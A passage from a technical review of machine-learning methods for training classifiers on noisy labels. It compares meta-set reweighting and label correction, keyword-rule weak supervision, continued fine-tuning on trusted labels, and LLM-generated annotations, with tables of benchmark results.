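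Weighting can at best remove a wrong label, so Zheng, Awadallah and Dumais (2021), in *Meta Label Correction for Noisy Label Learning*, train a second network to replace it. This network takes the main model's internal representation of an example and the example's noisy label, and returns a probability for each class. The main model trains on those probabilities. If its loss on the trusted examples is high after this training, the algorithm adjusts the correction network. In one of their illustrations, a picture of a dog was labeled "automobile". The weighting method Meta-Weight-Net failed to reduce the picture's weight, while the correction network gave "dog" the highest probability.

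For the reviews, correction could turn a mislabelled "I would not recommend this" into an extra example of a negative review. The correction network takes both the text and the label as input, so it can learn to correct a "positive" label only when "not" comes before "recommend".

One trial step shows only the immediate effect of a corrected label. Zheng and colleagues therefore let the main model take several steps before each adjustment, and found that one to ten steps worked well. Some methods for reward models, discussed later, learn weights over much longer stretches of training.

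Correction can also replace correct labels with wrong ones. *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares several correction methods. It reports that after Meta Label Correction, 73.1% of the labels were right on CIFAR-10 with 50% random noise, but only 15.0% were right on CIFAR-100 at the same noise rate, far fewer than before correction. Yet it also reports 52.7% test accuracy for the method on CIFAR-100, against 37.3% for ordinary training, so the quality of the corrected labels isn't a reliable guide to the final model's accuracy. The paper proposes a rival method, and more careful settings might improve the results for Meta Label Correction.

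Gold Loss Correction, by Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), leaves the labels alone and changes the loss. It uses the trusted labels to estimate a table $C$, in which $C_{ky}$ is the probability that an example of true class $k$ receives the noisy label $y$. Suppose 40% of positive reviews carry the label "negative" and all negative reviews carry the right one. The table is then:

| True class | Noisy label "positive" | Noisy label "negative" |
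|---|---|---|
| Positive | 60% | 40% |
| Negative | 0% | 100% |

If the trusted reviews also have noisy labels, the team can fill in the table by counting. Otherwise, it can train a classifier on the noisy labels and average its predictions over the trusted reviews of each class. With 50 trusted positive reviews, counting estimates the 40% figure with a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

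Cordeiro and Carneiro give the form of loss that uses such a table:

$$-\log \sum_k C_{k y_i}\, p_\theta(k \mid x_i).$$

The model still predicts the true class, but the table is used to convert that prediction into probabilities for the noisy label, and the loss compares those probabilities with the label in the data. Suppose the table shows that 60% of positive reviews are labeled positive and 40% negative. A model that is certain a group of reviews is positive then predicts labels in those proportions. If the group's labels match them, becoming less certain would not reduce the loss, whereas ordinary training would pull the model's confidence down to 60%.

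The table is easy to estimate for two classes, when it has only two unknown numbers, but with 100 classes it has 9,900. A more basic weakness is that it treats all examples of a class alike, as Zheng and colleagues note. It can record that 30% of negative reviews are mislabelled, but not that the mislabelled reviews are the ones containing "would not recommend". The method also estimates the table before it trains the final model, so it can't use what that model learns to improve the table.

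### Why the correction signal fades

In *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025) worked out how the weights change over a whole training run. They studied a version of reweighting in which each example's weight carries over from one step to the next. Weights start at one half and can move between 0 and 1. Labels are $+1$ or $-1$, and the loss is the squared error.

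Let $u_i$ be the residual of example $i$, meaning the model's prediction minus the label. In each step, the weight of noisy example $i$ changes approximately in proportion to

$$u_i \sum_j K(x_i, x_j)\, u_j,$$

where the sum runs over the meta set. $K(x_i,x_j)$ measures how similar two examples are to the network, and equals the product of the gradients of the network's outputs on them. In the classifier with two words, it is the number of those words that both reviews contain. The formula is the earlier product of gradients with the residuals written separately.

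Training begins with an alignment phase. The network's predictions start at zero, so each residual is just the label with its sign reversed, and the weight moves in the direction

$$y_i \sum_j K(x_i,x_j)\,y_j.$$

If similarity is positive within a class and negative between classes, the sum has the sign of the example's true class. The weight rises if the noisy label $y_i$ agrees with that sign and falls otherwise. By the end of this phase, all correctly labelled examples have weight 1 and all mislabelled ones have weight 0.

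During the filtering phase, the weights of mislabelled examples stay at zero. The model therefore trains only on correct labels, and its predictions on the meta set approach the trusted labels. But the residuals on the meta set also drive the weights. If the residuals shrink from 1 to 0.01, the signal that keeps a mislabelled example's weight at zero shrinks by the same factor. The formula for this signal is approximate, and its error doesn't vanish with the signal, so the error eventually becomes just as large.

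This is the start of the post-filtering phase, in which the weights may drift and mislabelled examples can re-enter training. The theorem shows only that their exclusion is no longer guaranteed, not that they will re-enter. In an experiment with two classes of handwritten digits, the weights of mislabelled examples drifted slightly and slowly away from zero.

The proof needs strong assumptions. The network must be fully connected and very wide, which keeps $K$ nearly constant during training, and the learning rate must be small. The similarity $K$ must also separate the classes well. For some $\gamma > 0$, it must be above $\gamma$ for every pair of examples from the same class and below $-\gamma$ for every other pair. Zhang and colleagues show that the proof also holds when the similarities are shifted by a constant, if the residuals on the meta set nearly cancel out.

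That last assumption removes most of the difficulty. If it held exactly, the sign of each example's similarity to a single trusted example would reveal its true class, and the team wouldn't need the noisy labels. The assumption also excludes the worst keyword errors. At the start of training, a network may represent "I would not recommend this film" as more similar to "I would recommend this film" than to other negative reviews. In that case, the alignment phase can raise the weight of the wrong label. The analysis explains why the signal fades more convincingly than it shows that the method will find the errors.

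Fading does seem to matter in practice. Zhang and colleagues trained Meta-Weight-Net with 2,000 trusted labels and recorded its test accuracy at the last epoch and at the best one. They compared it with a cheaper method of their own, feature-based reweighting:

| Dataset and noise | Meta-Weight-Net, last epoch | Meta-Weight-Net, best epoch | Feature-based reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% random | 85.8% | 91.2% | 92.3% |
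| CIFAR-10, 50% random | 74.5% | 85.6% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% class-dependent | 77.8% | 88.6% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% random | 63.0% | 67.5% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% random | 46.5% | 58.2% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% class-dependent | 45.3% | 53.4% | 73.2% |

Meta-Weight-Net lost between 4.5 and 11.7 points by the end of training, so a team using it would still need separate held-out labels to decide when to stop. Ren and colleagues found early stopping unnecessary for their algorithm. It calculates new weights for every batch, which may explain part of the difference.

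Feature-based reweighting avoids the trial update. It takes each example's representation from the network's second-to-last layer, subtracts the average representation of the meta set, and measures how similar each noisy example is to the trusted examples. It then subtracts the noisy example's average similarity to the second-closest class, so that on average only the closest class keeps a positive similarity. Similarity to trusted examples with the same label raises the noisy example's weight, and similarity to those with other labels lowers it. The printed formula has a minus sign that would lower the weights of well-matched examples, which is presumably a mistake. Because this rule compares labels instead of residuals, its signal doesn't vanish when the model has fitted the meta set.

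The method also beat FINE, the strongest earlier method in most of the comparisons, in five of the six settings. Its lead in those five ranged from about 1 point to more than 11, and it trailed by 0.3 points in the sixth, CIFAR-10 with 50% noise. On Clothing1M it scored 74.2%, against 68.9% for ordinary training. But FINE doesn't need trusted labels, so a method with 2,000 of them should do better. DivideMix doesn't need them either, and Wang and colleagues list it at 94.6% on CIFAR-10 with 50% random noise and 74.8% on Clothing1M. The training set-ups differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they raise doubts about how much the 2,000 labels help.

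### The meta set cannot measure the result

The labels in the meta set can shape the model even if it never trains on those examples directly. Ren and colleagues prove that the meta-set loss never rises if the learning rate is small enough and the algorithm uses the whole meta set at every step. This is reassuring about the optimisation, but it means that a falling meta-set loss is not evidence that the model is getting better at judging new reviews, since the loss would fall either way.

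Suppose an annotator labels 100 meta reviews by tossing a coin. For each one, the 20,000 noisy reviews will usually include some with similar wording and either label. The algorithm gives weight to those whose labels match the coin tosses, so the model can score well above 50% on the meta set without having learned anything true. Real trusted labels are much better than coin tosses, but the algorithm will fit their accidental features in the same way. A mistake in one trusted label can increase the weight of similar mistakes in the noisy set.

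The size of this leak depends on how much the algorithm can adjust. An algorithm that learns a separate weight for each of 20,000 reviews has many ways to fit 100 trusted labels. One that learns a single curve mapping loss to weight has fewer, and one that estimates a confusion table for two classes has only two numbers to fit. The leak is also larger when the meta set is part of the training data, as Ren and colleagues assume.

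A team needs labels outside the meta set to choose a checkpoint or report an accuracy. Ren and colleagues held out 5,000 further labels, as noisy as the training labels, to monitor training and tune the methods they compared against. That is reasonable for random noise, because noisy labels can still rank models well. With keyword errors, at least some of the held-out labels should be trusted ones. If the model does much better on the meta set than on trusted reviews the algorithm has never used, it has overfitted the meta set.

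### Which examples to label for the meta set

Researchers usually pick the meta examples at random. In *Learning to Select Pivotal Samples for Meta Re-weighting*, Wu, Stein and colleagues (2023) instead look for examples that will change the weights of the noisy ones the most, up or down. A trusted review barely changes those weights if its gradient has little in common with the gradients of the noisy reviews.

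They show that this goal is approximately a clustering problem. The algorithm groups the training examples by their gradients, giving more weight to those with large gradients, and an annotator labels the example nearest the centre of each group. The gradient depends on the true label, which isn't known yet, but with the usual classification loss it splits into a part that depends on the label and a part that doesn't. The algorithm clusters on the second part.

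One version looks only at the network's last layer and prepares the gradients in about 3 minutes. The other samples several layers and takes 2.5 hours. In the tests below, Wu and colleagues gave 60% of the training labels a fixed wrong class, so that, for instance, every affected 0 became a 1. They compared the slower version with random choice and with choosing the examples the model was least certain about:

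| Dataset | Trusted labels | Base model | Random | Least certain | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 20 | 51.7% | 85.7% | 76.4% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 40.2% | 76.0% | 74.5% | 80.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 27.2% | 45.3% | 44.7% | 53.1% |
| ImageNet-10 | 50 | 38.0% | 59.8% | 51.0% | 63.7% |

Clustering beat random selection by 4 to 9 points. Picking the least certain examples, a common strategy for deciding what to label, was worse than picking at random on every dataset. The benefits were less consistent with random noise. On CIFAR-10, clustering gave 80.4%, but 50 randomly chosen trusted labels gave 73.6%, below the base model's 77.7%, so a small, badly chosen meta set can apparently make the model worse.

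The improvement seems to come from hard examples near the boundary between classes. On MNIST with 80% of the labels wrong, Wu and colleagues checked how often a correctly labelled example had a higher weight than a mislabelled one. With random meta examples, it did in 92% of pairs overall, but in only 59% of pairs among the 1,000 training examples nearest the boundary. The two clustering versions raised that 59% to 78% and 85%.

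For the film reviews, clustering might put the phrases with "not recommend" in their own group, which would guarantee them a trusted label. But the labelled reviews are then no longer a random sample, so even before any training, a model's accuracy on them would be a biased estimate of its accuracy on reviews in general.

### Whether the meta set can itself be noisy

Noisy labels can sometimes choose a checkpoint, so it is natural to ask whether they can also guide the weights. For two classes and random flips, the answer follows from the gradient. If the flip rate is $e$, the average noisy label is $e + (1-2e)y$, and the factor $p - y$ in the gradient becomes, on average,

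$$(1-2e)(p-y) + e(2p-1).$$

The first term is the trusted gradient scaled by $1-2e$. The second is zero when the model predicts 50% and otherwise pulls its predictions towards 50%. Early in training, when predictions are still near 50%, the gradient from a noisy meta set therefore points in the right direction on average, and the team can make up for the weaker signal with more labels.

Wang and colleagues built a correction method on this idea. Their theoretical argument is essentially the theorem that Chen and colleagues proved for validation sets. It requires the same conditions (noise that depends only on the true class, and a correct label more common than any particular wrong one). It doesn't cover the imperfect classifiers that guide the correction.

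The method starts with a network that has learned to represent images without using labels. It splits the noisy training set in half at random and fits a linear model to the labels of one half. It then adjusts those labels so that the linear model better predicts the labels of the other half. Repeating this with new random halves eventually covers nearly all of the training set. Between rounds, the method improves the network with semi-supervised learning, using the labels that look most reliable.

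With 80% random label noise on CIFAR-10, the method produced corrected labels that were 96.9% accurate and reached 95.2% test accuracy. At 90% noise it scored 95.0%, compared with 92.8% for DMLP, which corrects labels using a trusted meta set. On Clothing1M, which has real label errors, the method scored 76.0%, compared with 75.8% for Meta Label Correction, which does use trusted labels.

Much of the method's accuracy comes from semi-supervised learning. Without the noisy meta set, the method still reached 92.1% on CIFAR-10 at 80% noise. The meta set added about 3 points there and 9 on CIFAR-100. The method uses half of the training set, or 25,000 images, as its meta set at any one time, so it replaces a few trusted labels with many noisy ones.

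Wang and colleagues also tested whether an algorithm could pick out a cleaner meta set from the noisy data. They tried choosing examples with a low loss, examples whose labels matched those of their neighbours, and examples near the centre of a cluster. With 40% class-dependent noise, 93.0% of the training labels were correct after correction with a random noisy meta set. The figure was 90.1% with clustering and 82.7% with neighbour matching, while the low-loss rule couldn't correct the labels at all. This is probably because these rules favour easy examples, which don't represent the rest of the data well. The comparison didn't include a meta set of trusted labels, so it doesn't show how much those would have helped.

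Keyword rules violate this assumption. In the example with two words, suppose the rule also labels the meta set, so that "I would not recommend it" becomes positive there too. The meta-set gradient is then (−0.5, −0.25), which gives all the weight to the mislabelled noisy review and none to the correctly labelled one. The fixed substitutions that Wu and colleagues used also violate the assumption. At 60% noise, the wrong label outnumbers the right one in every class, so a noisy meta set of any size would favour the wrong label. By contrast, 50 trusted labels raised their accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 40% to 76% when they chose the examples at random, and to 81% when they used the slower clustering version.

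## Training on the trusted labels directly

The trusted labels in a meta set could also be used as ordinary training data. This is simpler than learning a weight for each of 20,000 noisy reviews, and the model learns from the trusted labels directly instead of through their effect on other examples. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues compared the two uses on the eight WRENCH datasets listed earlier.

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, the smaller standard version of RoBERTa, to compare five ways to learn from noisy labels, and ran each experiment five times with different random seeds. The simplest method is plain fine-tuning, which treats the noisy labels as correct. Two others, the reweighting algorithm of Ren and colleagues and Meta Label Correction, use the trusted labels as a meta set. The last two, BOND and COSINE, use self-training. A model first learns from the noisy labels, then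 relabels the training examples and trains again on its own labels, giving more weight to the confident ones. COSINE also trains the model to represent examples with the same label similarly.

### Choosing a model without trusted labels

A team can apply its keyword rules to new reviews without training a model, so Zhu and colleagues counted a trained model as useful only if it beat the rules. They measured the gain relative to the rules' accuracy. On IMDb, where the rules are about 74% accurate, a model with 85% accuracy has a relative gain of 15%.

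They chose settings and stopping points in three ways: with trusted validation labels, with validation labels from the same rules as the training labels, and with no validation labels. In the last case, they drew five combinations of settings at random. The two meta-set methods can't run without validation data, so that comparison excludes them.

All five methods beat the rules when the validation labels were trusted. They barely beat them when the rules also supplied the validation labels, and the chosen models were then no better than models with random settings. Keyword rules make the same mistakes in the validation set as in the training set, so validation favours models that copy those mistakes, whereas the label errors in the earlier image experiments were mostly random.

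### Choosing with trusted labels or training on them

The methods needed only a small number of trusted labels to choose a model. Zhu and colleagues tried 5 to 50 labels per class. For the two datasets about names in text, where one sentence can contain several names, they tried 50 to 500 sentences. In most cases a few labels were enough to beat the rules, and the gains levelled off at about 30 labels per class or 200 sentences. On IMDb, however, every method except reweighting kept improving.

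A plateau of this kind is to be expected, because a validation set can only pick the best candidate on offer. If the team has 20,000 candidates, counting every checkpoint of every run, its choice conveys at most

$$\log_2 20{,}000 \approx 14 \text{ bits}$$

of information, however many labels go into it. A hundred training labels for a task with two classes can convey up to 100 bits.

Zhu and colleagues then trained on the same small sets of trusted labels and ignored the noisy data. They tried ordinary fine-tuning and three variants that keep most or all of the pre-trained model fixed. LoRA and adapters train a small number of added parameters, and BitFit trains only the constant terms in each layer. Zhu and colleagues compared the results with those of COSINE, which used the trusted labels only for validation.

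With about five or fewer labels per class, COSINE did better than direct training. With 10 per class, LoRA beat COSINE on three of the four text-classification datasets. On the fourth, AGNews, COSINE still led LoRA by about 1 point at 20 per class, but adapters beat COSINE. On the two relation-classification datasets, direct training often caught up at 10 to 20 per class. On the named-entity dataset CoNLL-03, direct training won with only 50 sentences, the smallest number tried. On OntoNotes, also a named-entity dataset, it needed 400, which is still only about 0.3% of the number of noisy sentences that COSINE trained on.

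Direct training didn't need any validation labels. Zhu and colleagues picked one set of hyperparameters at random from the ranges in earlier papers, used it for every dataset, trained for 6,000 steps and kept the last checkpoint. With 32 examples per step, training uses each of 100 trusted labels 1,920 times. The training loss usually converged within 300 steps. Zhu and colleagues found that overfitting to trusted labels did not hurt accuracy on new examples, although so much repetition would be harmful with noisy labels.

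The comparison slightly favours direct training, because it includes four variants and uses test results to identify the best one. A team without validation labels wouldn't know to use adapters on AGNews and LoRA elsewhere. However, Zhu and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on the performance achievable with a few labels. They cite a prompting method that reached 85.9% on AGNews with four labelled examples in total, while COSINE needed 20 validation labels to reach 84.2%.

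They tested only the two extremes, using all the trusted labels for validation or all of them for training. In a reward-model experiment discussed later, splitting the labels between the two worked best.

### Continued fine-tuning

Training only on trusted labels wastes whatever the noisy ones could teach. Continued fine-tuning uses both, in two stages:

1. The model trains on the noisy labels, and the team uses the trusted labels to choose the settings and the stopping point.
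2. Starting from the chosen model, training continues on the same trusted labels alone, again for a fixed 6,000 steps.

Zhu and colleagues added the second stage to COSINE, to reweighting and to plain fine-tuning on noisy labels. It helped in most cases, even with five labels per class. Plain fine-tuning improved the most, and then matched or beat the two more elaborate methods. Reweighting improved less, and got worse on Yelp and OntoNotes. Zhu and colleagues suggest that reweighting had already gained most of the benefit of the trusted labels by using them to set the weights.

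The extra training time and tuning that the elaborate methods require are hard to justify. One training run on AGNews took 0.2 hours with plain fine-tuning, 0.6 with COSINE and 2.0 with reweighting. COSINE also has many more settings to tune. The search ranges in these experiments allow 216 combinations for COSINE and nine for plain fine-tuning.

With 50 trusted labels per class, or 500 sentences, the noisy data contributed little. On six of the eight datasets, continued fine-tuning improved on the trusted labels alone by less than 1%. Zhu and colleagues add that writing rules also takes time, because someone has to understand the task and turn that understanding into a program. That person might have labelled a few hundred examples in the same time.

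Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, repeated part of the experiment with their own code. In their version, the model that trained only on noisy labels used the trusted ones for early stopping:

| Dataset | Trusted labels per class | Trusted labels only | Noisy labels only | Continued fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 5 | 76.9% | 86.3% | 82.0% |
| AGNews | 50 | 87.5% | 85.9% | 87.1% |
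| Yelp | 5 | 76.7% | 84.3% | 91.5% |
| Yelp | 50 | 94.7% | 86.8% | 94.3% |
| IMDb | 5 | 63.0% | 81.9% | 79.4% |
| IMDb | 50 | 86.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| TREC | 5 | 60.3% | 66.2% | 81.5% |
| TREC | 50 | 91.1% | 67.8% | 91.0% |
| ChemProt | 5 | 42.0% | 51.8% | 57.3% |
| ChemProt | 50 | 70.7% | 58.3% | 73.7% |
| SemEval | 5 | 74.7% | 83.6% | 86.8% |
| SemEval | 50 | 85.5% | 83.7% | 91.6% |

(SemEval doesn't have enough validation examples for 50 per class, so its last row uses fewer.)

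With five trusted labels per class, continued fine-tuning beat training on the trusted labels alone by 5 to 21 points. With 50 per class, the two were within half a point on AGNews, Yelp and TREC, but continued fine-tuning still led by 2 to 6 points on the other three datasets. These results are somewhat more favorable to noisy data than the original result. On AGNews and IMDb, however, the second stage of training lowered accuracy when it used five trusted labels per class, so a team with only 10 trusted reviews might do better to use them only for early stopping.

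### Why the order matters

Zhu and colleagues also trained on both kinds of label at once, either by mixing the trusted examples into the noisy training set or by filling half of every batch with trusted examples. Continued fine-tuning beat both methods in most cases, sometimes by a wide margin.

The film reviews show why. Suppose 2% of reviews contain a phrase like "would not recommend" and the rules label all of them positive. The 20,000 noisy reviews then include 400 such reviews with the wrong label, while 100 trusted reviews include about two with the right one. If the team mixes the two sets, 99.5% of the labels on such reviews are still wrong. If half of each batch is trusted, about half of these labels are wrong, and a model that relies on the phrase learns that such reviews are positive half the time. The second stage of continued fine-tuning uses only trusted labels, so all the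 labels on such reviews are negative.

The second stage can work with so few labels because the model has already learned a lot about language in pre-training. To test this, Zhu and colleagues trained three versions of RoBERTa on noisy labels: the ordinary one, pre-trained on about 100 billion words by their count, and two others pre-trained on only 10 million and 1 million. During training, they compared each model's predictions with both the trusted and the noisy labels of the test set. The models with little pre-training fitted the noisy labels faster than the trusted ones and struggled to beat the rules at any point. Early in training, the ordinary model's predictions agreed more with the trusted labels than with the noisy ones, although it had trained only on noisy labels. Its predictions later moved towards the noisy labels too, so the team still has to stop the first stage before that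 happens.

Another experiment varied how often the trusted labels agreed with the noisy labels on the same examples. Performance was best when about half of them agreed and fell substantially when more than 70% did. Even when none agreed, the method did reasonably well on every dataset except TREC.

Trusted labels that contradict the rules are useful because the logistic loss gives a label a larger gradient the more confidently the model predicts the opposite answer. Suppose the model is 95% confident in the rules' answers after the first stage. A trusted label that agrees with the rules then produces a gradient of size 0.05 with respect to the logit, and one that contradicts them produces a gradient of size 0.95. If 80% of the trusted labels agree with the rules, the other 20% still contribute about five-sixths of the total gradient size. The labels that agree mostly reinforce what the model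 has already learned, including its mistakes.

In a random sample, the trusted labels agree with the rules as often as the rules are right, which is about 74% of the time on IMDb and 81% on AGNews. A random sample is therefore already in the range where performance falls. To find 50 IMDb reviews that the rules get wrong, a team would have to label about 190 at random. The experiment didn't account for this extra labelling, because it held constant only the number of labels used in training. A team could save effort by labelling reviews on which the rules disagree with one another, but the sample would no longer be random.

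### Harder tasks and better rules

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they worked only in English, where strong pre-trained models exist, and that direct training may do worse in languages without them. They also acknowledge that their noisy labels came mostly from simple rules, and that a team that already knows its labels' error rate might use it to set some hyperparameters without trusted validation data.

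Zhang and colleagues argue that the main problem is the choice of datasets. The tasks in WRENCH tend to have few classes, often of similar size, and to need little special knowledge, and some of the rules are poor. They built a new benchmark, BOXWRENCH, with more classes, less balanced data and more carefully written rules. For each task they looked for the crossover point, the number of trusted labels at which training on them alone matches the better of weak supervision and continued fine-tuning. On four of six text datasets from WRENCH, it was below 200. On the new tasks it was higher:

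| Task | Classes | Crossover point | Trusted labels used | Continued fine-tuning | Trusted labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 (questions to a bank) | 77 | Above 1,000 | 250 | 75.2% | 57.1% |
| Amazon31 (product category of a review) | 31 | Above 1,000 | 1,451 | 74.3% | 73.6% |
| Claude9 (unfair terms of service) | 9 | Above 200 | 200 | 58.2% (F1) | 34.7% (F1) |
| ChemProt with new rules | 10 | About 1,600 | 803 | 77.8% | 77.3% |
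| MASSIVE18 (requests to a voice assistant) | 18 | 500 to 1,000 | 508 | 86.3% | 85.5% |

The last three columns compare the two methods at a single number of trusted labels. The scores are accuracies, except on Claude9, where they are F1 scores averaged over the classes. F1 combines the share of a model's detections that are right with the share of real cases it finds, and averaging it over the classes makes rare kinds of unfair clause count as much as common ones. In Claude9, more than 90% of the sentences belong to a single class, and both models reach about 91% accuracy.

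The ChemProt result shows how much the rules matter. Several of the original rules were poorly written. One that looks for "not", for example, also matches "notable". With advice from a doctoral student in neuroscience, Zhang and colleagues put spaces around such keywords, removed rules that were often wrong, and changed others to check how far the keyword was from the chemical and the protein. The share of covered examples that the rules labelled correctly rose from 55% to 63%, and the crossover point, measured by F1, moved from about 800 trusted labels to about 1,600. The figure of 1,600 is uncertain because, in the paper's F1 results for ChemProt, a model trained on trusted labels hardly improves between 100 and 1,607 labels, while in its main accuracy results the same kind of model rises from 50% to 82%.

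Rules written for one language can also be reused for others. For the Chinese and Japanese versions of MASSIVE18, Zhang and colleagues machine-translated the requests into English and applied the English rules. The crossover points were above 1,000 labels. For Norwegian, with less unlabelled text available, they also translated labelled English requests into Norwegian, and the crossover point rose above 1,500.

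These numbers are more consistent with those of Zhu and colleagues than they seem. A thousand labels on Banking77 is only 13 per class, which is within the 10 to 20 per class at which direct training usually overtook COSINE. A crossover point also doesn't show how far apart the two methods are before they meet. On Amazon31, continued fine-tuning stays ahead beyond 1,000 labels, but by less than 1 point at 1,451. On Banking77, it leads by 18 points at 250 labels and by 7 at 500, and these larger leads are a much stronger reason to write rules.

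BOXWRENCH counts the trusted labels used for early stopping. At each point on the curve, all the methods have the same trusted labels, and Zhang and colleagues picked the hyperparameters at random instead of tuning them. But the crossover points leave out the further examples with trusted labels that the people who wrote the rules had studied, 250 for most tasks and 24 for Claude9.

Counting the 250 labels used to write the rules changes the result on Banking77. Continued fine-tuning with 250 trusted labels reached 75.2%, but that makes 500 labels in total, and training directly on 500 labels also reached 75.2%. With 62 trusted labels, continued fine-tuning reached 56.5% using 312 labels in total, while direct training reached 57.1% with only 250. Weak supervision therefore has no clear advantage when all the labels are counted. A team could probably recover some of the advantage by reusing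 the 250 development labels in the second stage, which the experiments didn't try. However, the rules are likely to be unusually accurate on the examples their writers studied, so those labels would contradict the rules less often and teach the model less than new labels would.

The advantage of using rules holds up much better on Claude9. Continued fine-tuning with 50 trusted labels scored 34.5%, about the same as direct training on 200, and counting the 24 development examples as well makes little difference. One of the researchers, a law graduate student, wrote the rules. If the 24 examples were a random sample, about two of them contained an unfair clause, so most of the rules must have come from what the student already knew. Rules seem most useful in cases like this, where an expert can describe an unfair clause far more quickly than a model can learn to recognize one from a random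 sample of labels.

### Labels written by large language models

Keyword rules are no longer the obvious source of cheap labels, because a large language model can label each text directly. Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*, spent less than 70 cents on comparing three language models and having the best one label 11,451 tweets. The task was to decide whether a tweet contained concrete information about a specific cyber threat. They also had 1,497 tweets with trusted labels from two human experts, and they trained four small language models on different combinations. These are the average F1 scores over five runs:

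| Model | 1,497 trusted | 1,497 machine-made | 11,451 machine-made | Trusted and machine-made mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTI-BERT | 95.4% | 92.4% | 93.1% | 93.2% |
| CySecBERT | 95.1% | 92.2% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| SecRoBERTa | 93.5% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 93.9% |
| SecureBERT 2.0 | 94.7% | 91.7% | 92.6% | 94.5% |

Models trained on the machine-made labels scored about 1 to 2 points lower than those trained on the trusted labels, so having nearly eight times as many labels didn't make up for their lower quality. Adding the machine-made labels to the trusted ones made three of the four models worse. The small differences may not be reliable, because the test set has only 400 tweets and leaves out those on which the experts disagreed. Kurniawan and colleagues mixed the two kinds of label in one training set, an approach that did poorly for Zhu and colleagues, and did not try continued fine-tuning.

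*khammoon* (2026) describes a program that splits Thai text into its smallest meaningful units, using a model trained in two stages. After training on labels from a language model, it reached an F1 score of 97.7% on a development set. Further training on human labels alone raised this to 99.7%. When machine-made labels made up half of the second-stage data, the score was 0.43 points lower. Correcting the machine-made labels in two rounds raised the first-stage score to 99.6%, but made almost no difference to the score after the second stage on human labels. For a team with enough trusted labels for a second stage, cleaning the noisy ones may not be worth the work.

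How much a language model's labelling errors matter depends heavily on the task. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, trained RoBERTa-base on up to 5,000 labels, either trusted ones or labels from Qwen2.5, a family of openly available language models. Using labels from the 7-billion-parameter version instead of trusted ones lowered accuracy by less than 1 point on IMDb, but by 12 points on a dataset of political manifestos, where accuracy also levelled off early as the training set grew. The language model did worst on rare classes, and RoBERTa picked up the same weakness from its labels.

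Lu and Smith then replaced some of the machine-made labels with trusted ones. Replacing the labels the language model was least certain about did not help on the manifestos, but replacing those that changed when the prompt contained different examples raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.6%, close to the 83.6% with trusted labels throughout. A label that depends on the prompt is likely to be wrong, so this fits the finding that trusted labels are most useful where they contradict the noisy ones. *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) reports a similar benefit for synthetic data, where a language model writes the examples as well as the labels. Replacing up to 90% of the human training data for fact-checking and question answering with synthetic data lowered performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% caused a severe drop. Adding as few as 125 human examples to purely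 synthetic data improved the model.

Agreement between several language models is another way to find reliable labels. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), which matches company reports to accounting rules, kept only the pairs that three models labelled the same way. Training on 4,930 of these pairs gave results statistically indistinguishable from training on 1,616 human-labelled pairs. This is weak evidence that the two training sets are equally good, because one of the two tests covered only 25 regulations.

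For medical images, *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026) measured how many trusted labels it takes before adding noisy ones makes a model worse. BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical pictures and text, supplied up to 50,000 noisy labels. The score was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In one task, noisy labels raised AUC by up to 0.27 with 50 or fewer trusted labels, but any number of them lowered it with 100 or more. For chest X-rays with 15 kinds of finding, noisy labels began to lower AUC somewhere between 250 and 500 trusted labels. With 5,000 trusted labels, adding noisy ones lowered AUC by 0.08.

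Two of the WRENCH datasets allow a rough comparison of noisy and trusted labels for text. In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had several language models label the training sets and developed a method to correct the errors. Because of the 2023 results, they used only noisy labels for validation. On SemEval, which has nine relation types, their best model reached 71.7%, while in the replication by Zhang and colleagues, training on 45 trusted labels alone gave 74.7%. On TREC, Ye and colleagues reached 85.6% using the whole noisy training set of about 5,000 questions, while direct training gave 60.3% with 30 trusted labels and 91.1% with 300. The two groups used different base models, and the noisy labels came from 2024 language models, so newer ones would probably do better.

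## How many trusted labels to hold out

Zhu and colleagues either trained on all their trusted labels or kept them all for validation. A team with 200 trusted reviews could also split them, with perhaps 150 for training and 50 for validation. McAlinn and Takanashi (2025), in *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation*, observe that researchers usually choose such splits by convention, commonly 80/20 or five folds. They argue that the split should instead balance the model's accuracy, which improves with more training data, against the uncertainty in measuring it, which shrinks with more held-out data. A team that holds out labels to choose between models faces a similar tradeoff.

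### A formula and a worked example

Suppose the team has $N$ trusted labels, holds out $v$ of them, and uses those to choose between two candidates, such as two learning rates. The accuracy it can expect to lose is

$$L(v) = T(N-v) + \Delta\, P(v).$$

Here $T(n)$ is the accuracy lost by training on only $n$ trusted labels instead of an unlimited number, $\Delta$ is the difference in accuracy between the candidates, and $P(v)$ is the chance of picking the worse one. If the candidates disagree on a share $q$ of reviews, the approximation used earlier for two checkpoints gives

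$$P(v) \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt{v}}{\sqrt{q-\Delta^2}}\right).$$

With $v=0$ the team tosses a coin, so $P$ is one half.

Take $N=200$, $q=10\%$ and $T(n)=1/n$, so that training on 200 labels costs half a point of accuracy and training on 100 costs a full point. All the losses below are in percentage points:

| Held out | Training loss | Selection loss, 5-point gap | Total | Selection loss, 1-point gap | Total |
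|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 1.74 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 1.31 | 0.41 | 1.08 |
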